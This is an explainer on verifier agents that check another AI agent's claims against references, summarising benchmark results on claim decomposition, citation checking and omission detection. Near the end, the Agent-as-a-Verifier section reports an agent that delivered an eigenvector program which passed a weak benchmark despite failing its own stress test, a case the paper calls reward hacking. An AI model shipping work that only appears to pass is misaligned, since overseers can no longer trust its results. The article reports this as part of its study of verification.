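# AI agents that check another agent's claims against a reference

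## What it means to check another agent's grounding

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps and uses tools. A plain chatbot answers from the conversation and its model's training, while an agent can also search the web, query a database or run code, then use the result to choose its next step. Google Cloud's guide to agent design lists an agent's parts as a model, a defined set of tools, and a system prompt, which is a written instruction that sets out the task and when to use each tool. Agents range from a simple customer support agent that looks up an order before it replies to a "deep research" agent that reads many web pages and writes a long report with citations.

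Agents sometimes make claims that their sources don't support, so many builders add a second agent that compares the first agent's answer with documents or data and flags unsupported claims. This raises the questions of how to arrange the check (what the second agent sees, when it runs, and what happens after it flags a claim) and how far to trust its verdict, since the documents can be wrong or incomplete.

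### Why answers contain unsupported statements

In the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. It picks up grammar and spelling because they follow patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved for a simplified setting that the error rate on such patternless facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times in the text.

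Later training removes many of these errors, but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while a blank scores zero. Kalai and colleagues point out that on one factual quiz, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

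Tools help because an agent can look the birthday up, but they also add a source of error. In a research system, one agent searches, another takes notes and a third writes, and the text changes at each handover. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) sampled output at each stage of AI-Q, an open-source research system from Nvidia, and compared it with that stage's input. They found faults in 3.8% of the passages that the searcher copied from a single document, 62.0% of its summaries across several documents and 70.8% of the note-taking agent's notes. Some of these faults were missing or incomplete citations, but 79% of those in the notes were statements that the input did not fully support. The note-taking agent ran on a small model, which probably explains some of the faults in its notes.

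People can check such text, but slowly. The graduate students who tested the method of Hirsch and colleagues needed about ten minutes per sentence, so a report with sixty checkable sentences would take one person ten hours. Software is faster. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) tested their checking system, SAURON, which graded ten long agent runs in 17 minutes. But according to Google Cloud, each check requires at least one extra model call, and each round of revision adds further delay and expense.

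### The basic terms

The agent that writes the answer is the generator. A claim is a statement in the answer that someone can check separately. For example, "the plant opened in 1987 and employs 412 people" contains two claims. The verifier is the agent that judges whether the claims have backing. Its reference standard is whatever documents, data, definitions or tests it treats as correct for this purpose. A claim is grounded if a stated source backs it. For each claim, the verifier returns a verdict, such as supported, contradicted or not verifiable. "Not verifiable" is an abstention, which means the verifier cannot settle the claim either way.

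A critic is a verifier that also tells the generator what to revise. Google Cloud describes a critic that can approve an answer, reject it or return it with feedback. The system in *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) has a critic called the "verifier". It either approves a result of "support", "refute" or "not enough info", or returns "revise" with a list of corrections.

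A verifier can pass a claim it should have flagged (a false acceptance) or flag a claim that is in order (a false alarm). Sanayei and colleagues measured both errors on 637 pairs of agent runs, in which one run of each pair contained a planted fault and the other was clean. SAURON caught 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean runs, or about 19 false acceptances and 13 false alarms. Because the researchers had planted the faults, they knew in advance which runs were bad. With an ordinary answer, somebody first has to decide whether it is bad, and that decision depends on which question the check is meant to answer.

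### Grounded, true and complete

Three questions are easy to confuse. Does the source back the claim? Is the claim true? Does the answer contain everything it should?

The word "hallucination" makes the confusion worse because people use it for both false claims and ungrounded ones. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements", while Hirsch and colleagues use the word for a sentence that the agent's input does not support. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the term first covered text without a basis in the input, and writers extended it to factual error in general as models improved.

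A claim's grounding needs to be checked separately from its truth. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines a report on removing alcohol from wine. The report gives operating temperatures for a machine called a spinning cone column and cites a study for them. That study is about GoLo, a different process that has no moving parts and runs under other conditions. The citation therefore doesn't support the temperatures, though they could still be right for a spinning cone column.

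The study in this example did exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes between a source that fails to support a claim and a source that does not exist, and notes that most tests of research agents look only for the first problem. In one of those tests, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with web search.

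An answer can be incomplete even if every sentence in it is grounded and true. It can mislead by omitting something it should have contained, and a claim-by-claim check won't detect the omission because it examines only the claims that are present.

### Example: how many people worked at the plant?

A generator writes a report on a factory and states that the plant employed 412 people at the end of the year. The verifier can check this claim only against a public register of employers, since it has no access to the company's payroll. Assume that the register and the payroll count the same people on the same date, and that the payroll is correct.

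| Register lists | Payroll shows | Verdict from the register alone | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | 412 | supported | yes |
| 412 | 397 | supported | no |
| 397 | 412 | contradicted | yes |
| 397 | 397 | contradicted | no |

The verifier can tell the top two rows from the bottom two because the register differs between them, but it cannot tell the first row from the second or the third from the fourth. Everything it sees is identical within each of those pairs, so a better model with the same inputs would return the same verdicts. Some builders write this limit into their systems. *Veritas* (2026), which generates verifiers for agent tasks, instructs the agent to "check only what that evidence can witness".

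The verdict in the second row is correct if the verifier's job was to say whether the register supports the report. If the reader wanted to know how many people worked there, the same verdict is a false acceptance, and the "contradicted" in the third row is a false alarm. Both errors then come from the register, which the verifier used as its reference standard.

If the register has no entry for the plant, it neither supports nor contradicts the claim, and the right verdict is "not verifiable". Now suppose the register lists 412 workers but also records that the company has given notice to 150 of them. A report that gives only the headcount passes the check, but it omits the most important fact for a reader deciding whether to lend the company money.

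Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the difference between support and truth into symbols. Let R be the reference and c a claim. R ⊨ c means that the reference provides sufficient evidence for the claim, and R ⊨ ¬c that it contradicts the claim. Two rules for flagging an answer follow:

- **Support rule:** flag the answer if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ c does not hold.
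- **Correctness rule:** flag the answer if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c holds, or any specific claim that is untrue.

The support and correctness rules give different results when an answer adds a true detail that the reference lacks. If the reference answer is only a name and the model gives the name and a correct year, the year fails the support rule but passes the correctness rule.

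The choice of rule has a large effect. Valjakka and colleagues had three small models answer 300 questions each, and a human annotator judged 499 of the 900 answers factually correct and 401 incorrect. Labels like these, which researchers treat as correct when testing a verifier, are called gold labels. When prompted to check whether the reference supported each answer, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 correct answers and missed 4 wrong ones. When prompted to check whether each answer was correct, it flagged 76 correct answers and missed 47 wrong ones, which is 305 fewer false alarms but 43 more false acceptances.

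Most of the 381 flags were probably fair answers to the question in the prompt. They count as errors only because the gold labels record whether a claim is true. Models also differed in how they interpreted the question. Claude Opus 4.7 raised 84 false alarms under the same support prompt. A verifier's prompt therefore needs to specify how to treat missing details, since even a stronger model may not infer what was intended.

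The correctness rule only partly solves the problem in the plant example. It flags the second row if somebody consults the payroll. It also flags the third row, where the claim is true, because the claim contradicts the register and the rule treats the reference as correct whenever it covers the point.

### How a verifier differs from other checks

A general quality score rates how thorough, clear or useful an answer is, but it is a poor guide to grounding. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) had a model grade investment reports by four research agents, all on models from 2025, on a scale from 1 to 4. They separately checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. Google's Gemini earned the highest quality grade, 2.31, with 69.6% of its claims supported, while OpenAI's agent scored 2.02, with 86.0% supported. Hirsch and colleagues found a more extreme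 case in TrajectoryKit, an open-source system on a small model. Its reports were competitive with a rival system's on general quality, but their cited sources supported only 7.1% of the claims that needed a citation. The main fault was inventing a precise statistic and linking to a page that did not contain it.

A grader can use a verifier's results, but the grade may barely change. Wu and colleagues gave the results of source checks to a model that compared pairs of reports. The model agreed with human preferences on 69 of 80 pairs, the same number as without the checks. Individual scores did change, including the evidence score for the wine report, which fell from 4 to 3 out of 5. A reader who sees only the overall preference would not learn the reasons for it. Some verifiers therefore return their evidence with the result. The verifier in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) records the checks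 it ran and anything it left unresolved, so that another person can repeat the checks and dispute the decision.

Asking a model to reread its own answer takes less work than checking the answer against a source, but it can only test whether the answer is internally consistent. Kalai and colleagues tried a version of this on four leading models with 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. The method catches guesses that change between attempts but misses a wrong answer that the model gives both times.

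A separate judge has a similar handicap if it sees only the answer. Sanayei and colleagues compared SAURON with such a judge, using the same underlying model for both. They scored each from 0 to 1, combining how many failures it caught with how many of its flags were right. SAURON, which could inspect the agent's recorded actions and the files and data the agent left behind, scored 0.96, while the judge scored 0.65.

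Fixed programs are at the other end. Examples include a database lookup and a unit test, which is short code that runs other code and compares the output with the expected result. For the plant, a program can fetch the register entry and compare it with 412, the same way every time. It cannot check whether the register supports the sentence "the workforce held steady through a difficult year" unless somebody first defines "steady" in numbers. Many verifiers therefore use programs where they can and a model for the rest. SAURON uses a program to compare an exact claim, such as a savings goal of $20,000, with the stored value. A claim that needs interpretation, for instance that a report attributes a month's overspending to one-off purchases, goes to a model call that receives only the claim and the cited passage. Sanayei and colleagues withhold everything else so that the proposing agent's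 reasoning does not sway the judgement.

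## How a verifier turns an answer into checked claims

Most verifiers split an answer into claims, decide what would settle each one, gather evidence, compare it with the claim, and return a verdict or abstain. They then combine the verdicts into a result for the whole answer. Scoring a long text claim by claim goes back to FActScore, a 2023 method by Min and colleagues that splits the text into single facts and checks each one against a knowledge source.

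### Splitting the answer

Suppose a report on the factory contains this passage: "The plant opened in 1987. It employed 412 people at the end of 2025, 6% more than a year earlier, and should do well under its new owner." The opening year, the headcount and the growth rate are checkable claims. "Should do well" is a prediction, which no register can confirm or refute. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a system that treats every statement as checkable may unfairly penalise a generator for examples and hypotheticals. But the prediction also contains a factual claim, that the plant has a new owner, which will go unchecked if the verifier misses it while splitting the text.

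Claims can also lose their context when they are extracted. "It employed 412 people" can't be checked without the plant and the date, so many systems rewrite each claim to make sense on its own, a step called decontextualisation. Pronouns are easier to handle than attributions. If the verifier shortens "according to the company, the plant employs 412 people" to "the plant employs 412 people", it will check a different claim from the one the generator made. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) addresses this by keeping the original sentence available. Its system splits a claim by who, what, when, where, why and how, finds passages for each part, and then scores those passages again against the full claim.

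Splitting an answer into too few claims also causes errors. In its error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that the system repeatedly treated a multi-part statement as one claim and passed it because the evidence supported one part.

### Gathering evidence

Next, the verifier has to work out what evidence would settle each claim. Searching the register for "6%" won't help it check "6% more than a year earlier", because the register lists only headcounts. It has to divide the current headcount by the previous year's. If the register lists 388 people for the previous year, then 412 / 388 = 1.062, and the claim is correct after rounding.

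Finding the right passage is often the hardest part of checking a claim. The fact-checking system in *TRUST Agents* (Gaddam, Bulusu Venkata et al., 2026) splits its documents into passages of about 160 words and ranks them against the claim, basing 60% of the score on shared words and 40% on similar meaning. A model labels each of the best passages as supporting the claim, contradicting it or insufficient to judge it. The system then weighs the labels and returns "true", "false" or "uncertain".

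On short US political statements, it returned "uncertain" about 70% of the time. A more elaborate version split the statements further and had a jury of four models, each with different standards, judge every part, but it returned "uncertain" even more often, about 82% of the time. Gaddam and colleagues mainly blame the document collection, a mix of Wikipedia pages and some news and government documents that often lacked the political background. Adding reviewers does not help when none of them has the relevant passage. They also used small models, which tend to default to "uncertain".

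Some verifiers search for evidence themselves instead of relying on what the generator found. *Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explores a document collection and reports what it finds. Its verifier receives only the generator's final statement, without the citations or reasoning. It splits the statement into sub-claims and checks them by searching the same documents, databases and web pages itself. Each sub-claim scores 1 or 0, and the generator gets back the average with comments. A sub-claim that the verifier cannot settle within its allotted turns also scores 0, so the score alone doesn't show whether a sub-claim was wrong or the evidence wasn't found.

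Independent searching can catch a number the generator invented, because the verifier has to find it again, but it will not catch a wrong number in a document both agents read. It also checks only the text the verifier sees. Nomad writes its full report after the verifier has approved the short statement, and a later step repairs the citations. Jia and colleagues scored the finished reports from 0 to 100 on how well the cited sources supported them. Nomad's reports on UN and World Health Organization documents scored 50.9, against 74.5 for OpenAI's o3-deep-research.

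### Comparing and combining

Partial support is easy to mistake for full support. If a source gives a plant's headcount as 412 for 2023 and the report gives it as 412 for 2025, the plant and the number match but the year does not. Some verifiers have a "partial" verdict for such cases, and their builders must decide whether it counts as a pass.

When a verifier splits a claim, it must check each part against its own evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested how much this matters on multi-part rumours from Twitter. Human annotators judged each sub-claim and marked the sentences that settled it. A model, Qwen3-14B, then judged the whole rumours, and the researchers scored it by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a system misses cases or labels cases wrongly.

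| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with human verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with human verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

Only the third row is a clear improvement on the first, and it depends on human verdicts, which a working verifier would not have. When the model received its own predicted verdicts instead, it scored 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. Splitting therefore helped when each sub-claim had its own evidence and most of the sub-claim verdicts were right, but it could do harm otherwise.

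Akhter and colleagues also argue that an abstention does less damage than a wrong verdict. They compared Qwen3-14B's verdicts on sub-claims with those of a small trained network. The network was less accurate but abstained on 35% of sub-claims, compared with 16% for Qwen3-14B. With matched evidence, the final scores were almost equal, at 0.596 and 0.584. The argument is plausible, but the network's results varied widely between runs, and it recognised only 4% of the false sub-claims.

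The last step is to combine the verdicts. A strict rule flags the whole answer if any claim fails. Assume that a verifier is right about each claim 90% of the time and that its errors are independent:

- If an answer has three true claims, it passes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, so the chance of a false alarm is 27%.
- If one of the three claims is false, the answer passes only if the verifier wrongly accepts that claim and rightly accepts the other two. The probability is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.08.
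- If an answer has twenty true claims, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

The strict rule makes false acceptances rarer but flags almost every long answer. Averaging avoids this, but a good average can hide that an important claim failed. In one Nomad run, the generator proposed that hiring more health and care workers would create jobs, help women and young people, and cushion the effect of automation on workers' share of national income. The verifier found good evidence for the supporting figures but none that measured the effect on workers' share. It still gave the statement 8 out of 10 and accepted it.

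A verifier can also follow the logic of the sentence. In TRUST Agents, a claim whose parts are joined by "and" holds only if every part holds, while a claim whose parts are joined by "or" holds if at least one does. An uncertain part can make the whole claim uncertain.

### Claim by claim or the whole answer?

Splitting an answer into claims adds work and errors, so a builder might prefer to have a model judge the answer as a whole. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compares the two approaches on 200 questions from each of three question sets. Every question had a reference answer and two answers to judge, one copied from the reference and one faulty. One prompt was to list the answer's claims and check each against the reference. The other was to judge the whole answer for correctness, completeness and unsupported detail. The table shows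 the range of accuracy across four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Fault in the faulty answers | Claim by claim | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| A common misconception (TruthfulQA) | 96.3–97.8% | 93.0–97.0% |
| Half of the answers to an ambiguous question missing (ASQA) | 55.0–77.8% | 69.8–85.0% |
| Half of a list missing (QAMPARI) | 92.8–97.5% | 99.3–99.8% |

Claim-by-claim judging was slightly better at catching misconceptions, although the difference was statistically clear for only two of the four models. It was worse at catching incomplete answers because it doesn't check for omissions. It also used more tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for) on both sets with incomplete answers.

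The ranking depends on how the gold labels treat incomplete answers. Zhang created these answers by cutting reference answers in half and labelling the halves "partially supported". Zhang also relabelled 60 answers by hand and judged nine of these halves fully supported. One of the nine gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment but left out its earlier passage. With the hand labels, claim-by-claim judging did better for all three models in that test, but only by one or two answers.

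Zhang's experiment also gave the model the reference and asked for everything in a single call, so it provides little evidence about verifiers that search separately for each claim. Besides accuracy, another reason to split an answer is that a list of verdicts shows the reader which sentence to look at.

### Checking a citation

A verifier can check whether a cited page opens, whether it is relevant to the claim, and whether it supports the claim. A program can do the first check by requesting the page and reading the server's status code. The other two usually need a model.

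*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a report defines a Taylor series as a finite sum of terms and cites an online calculus textbook. The citation passes the first two tests because the page opens and covers Taylor series, but it fails the third because the page defines them as infinite sums.

The researchers tested eight models on 624 pairs of a claim and a citation from one long report on 25 topics. They had altered about 60% of the claims, for instance by changing a date, reversing cause and effect or swapping in an irrelevant source. Six models proposed the gold labels, and a human reviewed every label. Of the 624 cited pages, 98.4% opened and 79.3% were relevant, but only 18.4% supported their claim. F1 combines the share of good citations that a model accepted with the share of accepted citations that were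 good.

| Model | Cost relative to the cheapest | F1, relevance | F1, support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.649 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.710 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.671 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.708 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.726 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.750 |

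More expensive models were not reliably better verifiers. The differences on support are small enough to be due to chance, and the two top-scoring models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, had both helped propose the gold labels.

The models rejected about 86% of the most subtly altered claims and nearly all of the plainly altered ones, such as a claim turned into its opposite. Their main error in judging support was rejecting citations that did support the claim. Depending on the model, they rejected between 18% and 47% of these, or 21 to 54 of the roughly 115 good citations among the 624 checked.

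All eight models were also too strict about relevance. The wording of the prompt probably contributed, because the prompt had them judge both whether the page covered the same topic as the claim and whether it provided "supporting information" for it. A page that contradicts a claim is relevant but not supportive, and Leung and colleagues found that models often disagreed about such pages. A verifier's prompts should therefore ask the two questions separately.

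### GANDR: an audit of legal answers

In law, a citation can point to a real and relevant clause that still doesn't establish the claim. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-agent system for this setting. The Drafter answers a legal question in a fixed five-part format and cites a retrieved passage for each claim. The Critic sees the question, the passages and the draft, but not the Drafter's reasoning. It splits the draft's explanation and application parts into claims and marks each as supported, partial, unsupported or miscited (citing the wrong rule).

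In one audit of a marketing agreement, the draft stated that "either party" could terminate for material breach. The Critic returned "partial" because the cited clause mentioned breach but not who could terminate. The draft also stated that the agreement did not address ownership of intellectual property, and cited a clause on revenue sharing. The Critic returned "unsupported". That was a fair verdict on the citation, but no single clause could have shown that the agreement omitted something. The Critic would have had to read the whole agreement to check that claim. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts don't yet handle such claims properly.

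To validate the audit, two law-trained annotators labelled 148 claims without seeing the Critic's verdicts. They agreed on 131, and those labels became the gold labels. The researchers counted partial, unsupported and miscited claims together as needing attention. The Critic correctly flagged 77 claims, wrongly flagged 19, and accepted 11 that needed attention. Its precision, the share of flagged claims that needed attention, was 0.802. Its recall, the share of claims needing attention that it flagged, was 0.875.

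The exact labels were much less reliable. The Critic and the annotators chose the same label, out of four, for only 45.8% of the claims, and the annotators confirmed just 15 of 35 "miscited" verdicts. A flag is therefore a reason to look at the source, but the type of fault it gives may be wrong.

The Critic would probably catch a smaller share of the claims that need attention in ordinary use than the recall figure suggests. The researchers sampled 37 claims for each of the four verdicts, so the Critic had flagged three quarters of the sample. Of the 35 claims in the gold set that it had passed, 11 (31%) needed attention. If it passed 80 of every 100 claims in everyday work and flagged 20, then at the same error rates it would correctly flag 16 and wrongly pass 25, for a recall of 16 / 41, or 39%. The two annotators, both collaborators on the project, also worked from the Critic's own list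 of claims, so they could not notice any that it had dropped while splitting the text.

GANDR releases any draft that has the right format, whatever the Critic's verdicts, so the audit does not determine which answers are released. GANDR released a draft in the first round in 98.6% of 925 runs, and no rewritten draft passed.

Qian and colleagues tried a stricter rule on their 185 legal questions, requiring 95% of the claims to pass the audit. They counted an answer as correct if its conclusion was right and every citation pointed to a passage the search had returned. Accuracy fell from 70.8% to 48.1% because the new rule triggered constant rewriting, which made the answers worse. Before the change, GANDR had beaten a single model using the same format, which scored 59.5%, but that lead did not come from the Critic, whose contribution is a list of warnings for the reader.

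### Agent-as-a-Verifier

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* applies the same steps to agents that both do a task, such as repairing a database or writing a program, and write about it. It uses six model roles, each in a separate session.

| Role | Job |
|---|---|
| Extractor | Lists the agent's claims and which claims rely on which |
| Obligation compiler | Writes the checks that each claim requires |
| Decomposition critic | Looks for missing checks and for checks that are too strict |
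| Oracle | Proposes a way to carry out each check |
| Executor | Runs the check and saves the result |
| Judger | Reviews whether the check was adequate and the executor ran it properly |

An ordinary program passes information between the roles and computes the verdicts, so no model can award a pass directly.

The extractor arranges the claims in a graph, with an arrow from each claim to any claim that relies on it. In one task, for example, an agent had to rank documents by similarity to a query and save the fifth. The arrows could lead from "this command printed a ranking" to "line 14 ranks fifth", and from there to "the saved file contains the right document". The extractor finishes before any check starts, so the results cannot influence which claims it lists.

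Each required check has a condition, a minimum type of evidence and a level of importance. Some conditions need only the log of the agent's actions, while others need the files the agent left behind. A "must" condition decides whether the result is acceptable, and a "should" condition only helps to rank candidates. For the final claim, the compiler receives the task and basic information about the starting state, but not the agent's answer or work, so the agent cannot replace the goal with an easier one, such as passing the tests it received.

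The critic tries to describe a case in which all the checks hold but the claim is false, or in which the claim is true but a check fails. If such an objection still stands after four rounds, the claim stays unverified. The remaining roles then propose, run and review the checks. A crash, a timeout or a failed review counts as a failed check and never as a pass. The program combines the outcomes into one of five verdicts, listed here from best to worst:

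- **Verified:** every required check held on conclusive evidence, including evidence from the delivered files.
- **Supported:** every check held, but some of the evidence was weaker, such as reading code without running it.
- **Partial:** the checks that ran held, but at least one could not run in the saved environment.
- **Unverified:** a check failed to complete, or all the evidence came from the agent's log.
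- **Refuted:** conclusive evidence showed that a "must" condition did not hold.

An intermediate claim takes the worst verdict of any claim it relies on, if that is worse than its own. The final claim keeps its own verdict, because an agent can reach a correct result by faulty reasoning.

The researchers first tested whether the verdicts could identify a successful run. They had five recorded runs of each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and in 36 tasks some runs had succeeded and others had failed. Agent-as-a-Verifier ranked a successful run top in 30 of these 36 tasks, compared with 24 for a judge that used the same model, GPT-5.6-luna, to score the recorded text. Most of the judge's scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55, so small differences decided its choices. However, a method got credit if any of the runs it tied for top had succeeded. This favours Agent-as-a-Verifier,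 because its five broad verdicts are more likely to tie than scores on a fine scale, so its lead may be somewhat smaller than it looks.

The six misses were of three kinds:

- In two tasks, the verifier passed a failed run because it checked the result against files that the agent itself had produced.
- In two, it refuted the only successful run by reading an instruction too literally.
- In two, it could not run the decisive checks. One of them needed an image model that was not available in the test environment.

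A stronger model, GPT-5.6-terra, avoided some errors of this sort. In the document-ranking task, it returned "partial", whereas GPT-5.6-luna had accepted a wrong answer because the answer matched the agent's own wrong ranking. But both models passed a database repair after checking it against the agent's own repaired database. Both also refuted a successful video program because it imported `sys`, a standard module that the task had not named.

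The researchers also let an agent use the verifier while it worked. The agent submitted claims and received any counterexamples in time to correct its work.

| Tasks | Total | Solved by the agent alone | Solved with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (reproducing software vulnerabilities) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

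In one mathematics problem, the agent's answer differed from the correct value by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for an ordinary numerical check to detect. The verifier showed analytically that the answer was wrong, and the agent corrected it.

The work took roughly ten times as long with the verifier. On the first two sets, the system also sent the agent back to work up to three times if it tried to stop without a completed verification. The unaided agent did not get the same amount of computation, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time and attempts. Each task ran only once with the verifier and once without.

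The verifier also found a fault the benchmark had missed. One Terminal-Bench task was to write a fast program that finds the largest eigenvalue of a matrix A and its eigenvector. A matrix only stretches its eigenvectors, so the results must satisfy Av = λv, where v is the eigenvector and λ the eigenvalue. For a 2 × 2 matrix with top row (a, b), the agent's program used the shortcut v = (b, λ − a), which is correct in exact arithmetic.

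The executor tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the shortcut fails. Its top row is (−5.4 × 10²³, −5.4 × 10²³) and its bottom row is (−0.53, 0.93). The true λ differs from a by less than 1, but at that size a computer's standard number format can only represent values about 67 million apart. The program therefore calculated λ − a as exactly zero and returned v = (−1, 0) after scaling. The second entry of Av is then 0.53, while the second entry of λv is 0, so Av = λv does not hold.

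The benchmark had given the program full marks, but it tested correctness on only one random matrix of each size and never checked the results of its speed test. The paper calls this reward hacking, meaning that the program earned the score without doing the task. The fault could also be an ordinary programming error, although the agent delivered the program after its own stress test had reported a failure on a 2 × 2 matrix. The benchmark's labels make the verifier's "refuted" verdict a false alarm, even though the program breaks an explicit condition of the task.

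## How a verifier finds what an answer leaves out

Suppose the leaflet for an invented painkiller contains seven statements:

- Take one tablet twice a day with food.
- Common side effects are heartburn and headache.
- Store the tablets below 25 °C.
- Do not take them with blood thinners, because the combination can cause serious bleeding.
- Stop taking them a week before an operation.
- The tablets contain lactose.
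- The manufacturer's address is 1 Mill Road.

A generator summarises the leaflet with the first three statements. The leaflet supports all three, so the summary passes a claim-by-claim check even though it omits the warning about blood thinners.

More accurate verdicts would not help a verifier find missing items. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical reviewer who can always tell whether a given item belongs in a set. The reviewer can find every wrong item by testing the items in the answer, but can test a missing item only after thinking of it.

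To find omissions, a verifier needs a list of what the answer should contain, and it must check the answer for each item. Like any reference standard, the list can be wrong. If it lacks a necessary warning, the verifier will pass a summary that omits the warning. If it includes something unnecessary, the verifier will raise a false alarm when a summary leaves it out.

### How well people and models notice omissions

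Omissions are common in some kinds of AI writing. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries of patient records in which clinicians found 46 omissions but only 5 unsupported statements.

Omissions can also be hard to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, November 2025) used 400 moral scenarios, each with an image and a short text. GPT-4V wrote step-by-step arguments for a moral judgment of each one. The researchers left some arguments intact and altered the others by removing an important step, contradicting an earlier step or inventing a detail. Each of 800 people read one argument and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. An updated version also reports results for six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

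| Planted error | People who reported an error | Detection by the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Step removed | 39.4% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50–88% |

People also reported an error in 15.5% of the intact arguments. They did not have to say what the error was, so some of the 39.4% had probably not noticed the missing step.

The models' detection rates depended heavily on the prompt. When given the same general question that people had answered, a model detected 31% of the omissions. When given definitions of the three error types, it detected 79%. It flagged 20% of the intact arguments with either prompt. A prompt that asked specifically about missing premises raised detection to 90%, but the model also flagged half of the intact arguments.

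A missing step in a moral argument is not quite the same as a missing fact in a summary, and some readers may have thought the step too obvious to need stating. The evidence on people is also mixed. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

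Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in models, in a setting closer to the leaflet. They built 500 pairs of notes on medical consultations. One note in each pair was complete, and the other had one fact removed, added or altered. A model then scored each note against the consultation transcript. Across eight versions of the prompt and scoring method, it gave the faulty note the lower score in 79–94% of pairs with an added or altered fact, but in only 50–63% of pairs with a removed fact. Ties counted as half, and random guessing would give 50%.

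Telling the model to look for missing information mostly made it flag more notes, both complete and incomplete. When it had to answer yes or no, it flagged 40–42% of the notes with an omission and 32% of the complete ones. Part of this weakness came from the model answering without reasoning first. With reasoning, one version improved from 57% to 67% on a subset of the pairs.

### The user's request and the expert's checklist

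The user's request is the easiest place to get a list of what an answer should contain. If someone asks for the dose and the side effects, the verifier can check that the answer contains both. A request may also state how many items to expect. If the user asks for the six members of a committee and the answer names five, the verifier can detect that one is missing, but it can't identify which one from the request alone. The request also won't cover what the user doesn't know to ask about. For example, a patient who has never heard that blood thinners interact with painkillers won't ask about the interaction.

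An expert can fill that gap by writing down what every answer of a certain kind should contain. Researchers call each such requirement a rubric. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well 18 models judge whether an agent's output meets a rubric. Each of its 2,458 cases has one output, one rubric and a yes-or-no gold label. In 1,615 cases the output is a research report, averaging about 7,100 tokens, and in the other 843 it is a coding agent's log, averaging about 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people labelled every case independently and agreed on 90.4%. The researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

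They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met rubrics and the share of unmet rubrics that a model judges correctly. Plain accuracy would be misleading because the coding agents met 698 of their 843 rubrics. A model that always answered "met" would be right 83% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

| Verifier | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
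| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best models came close to the human annotators, although the comparison favours the humans because the gold labels came from the annotators' own answers. The coding results are weaker evidence about omissions, since many of those rubrics concern how the agent behaved, such as whether it read a file before editing it.

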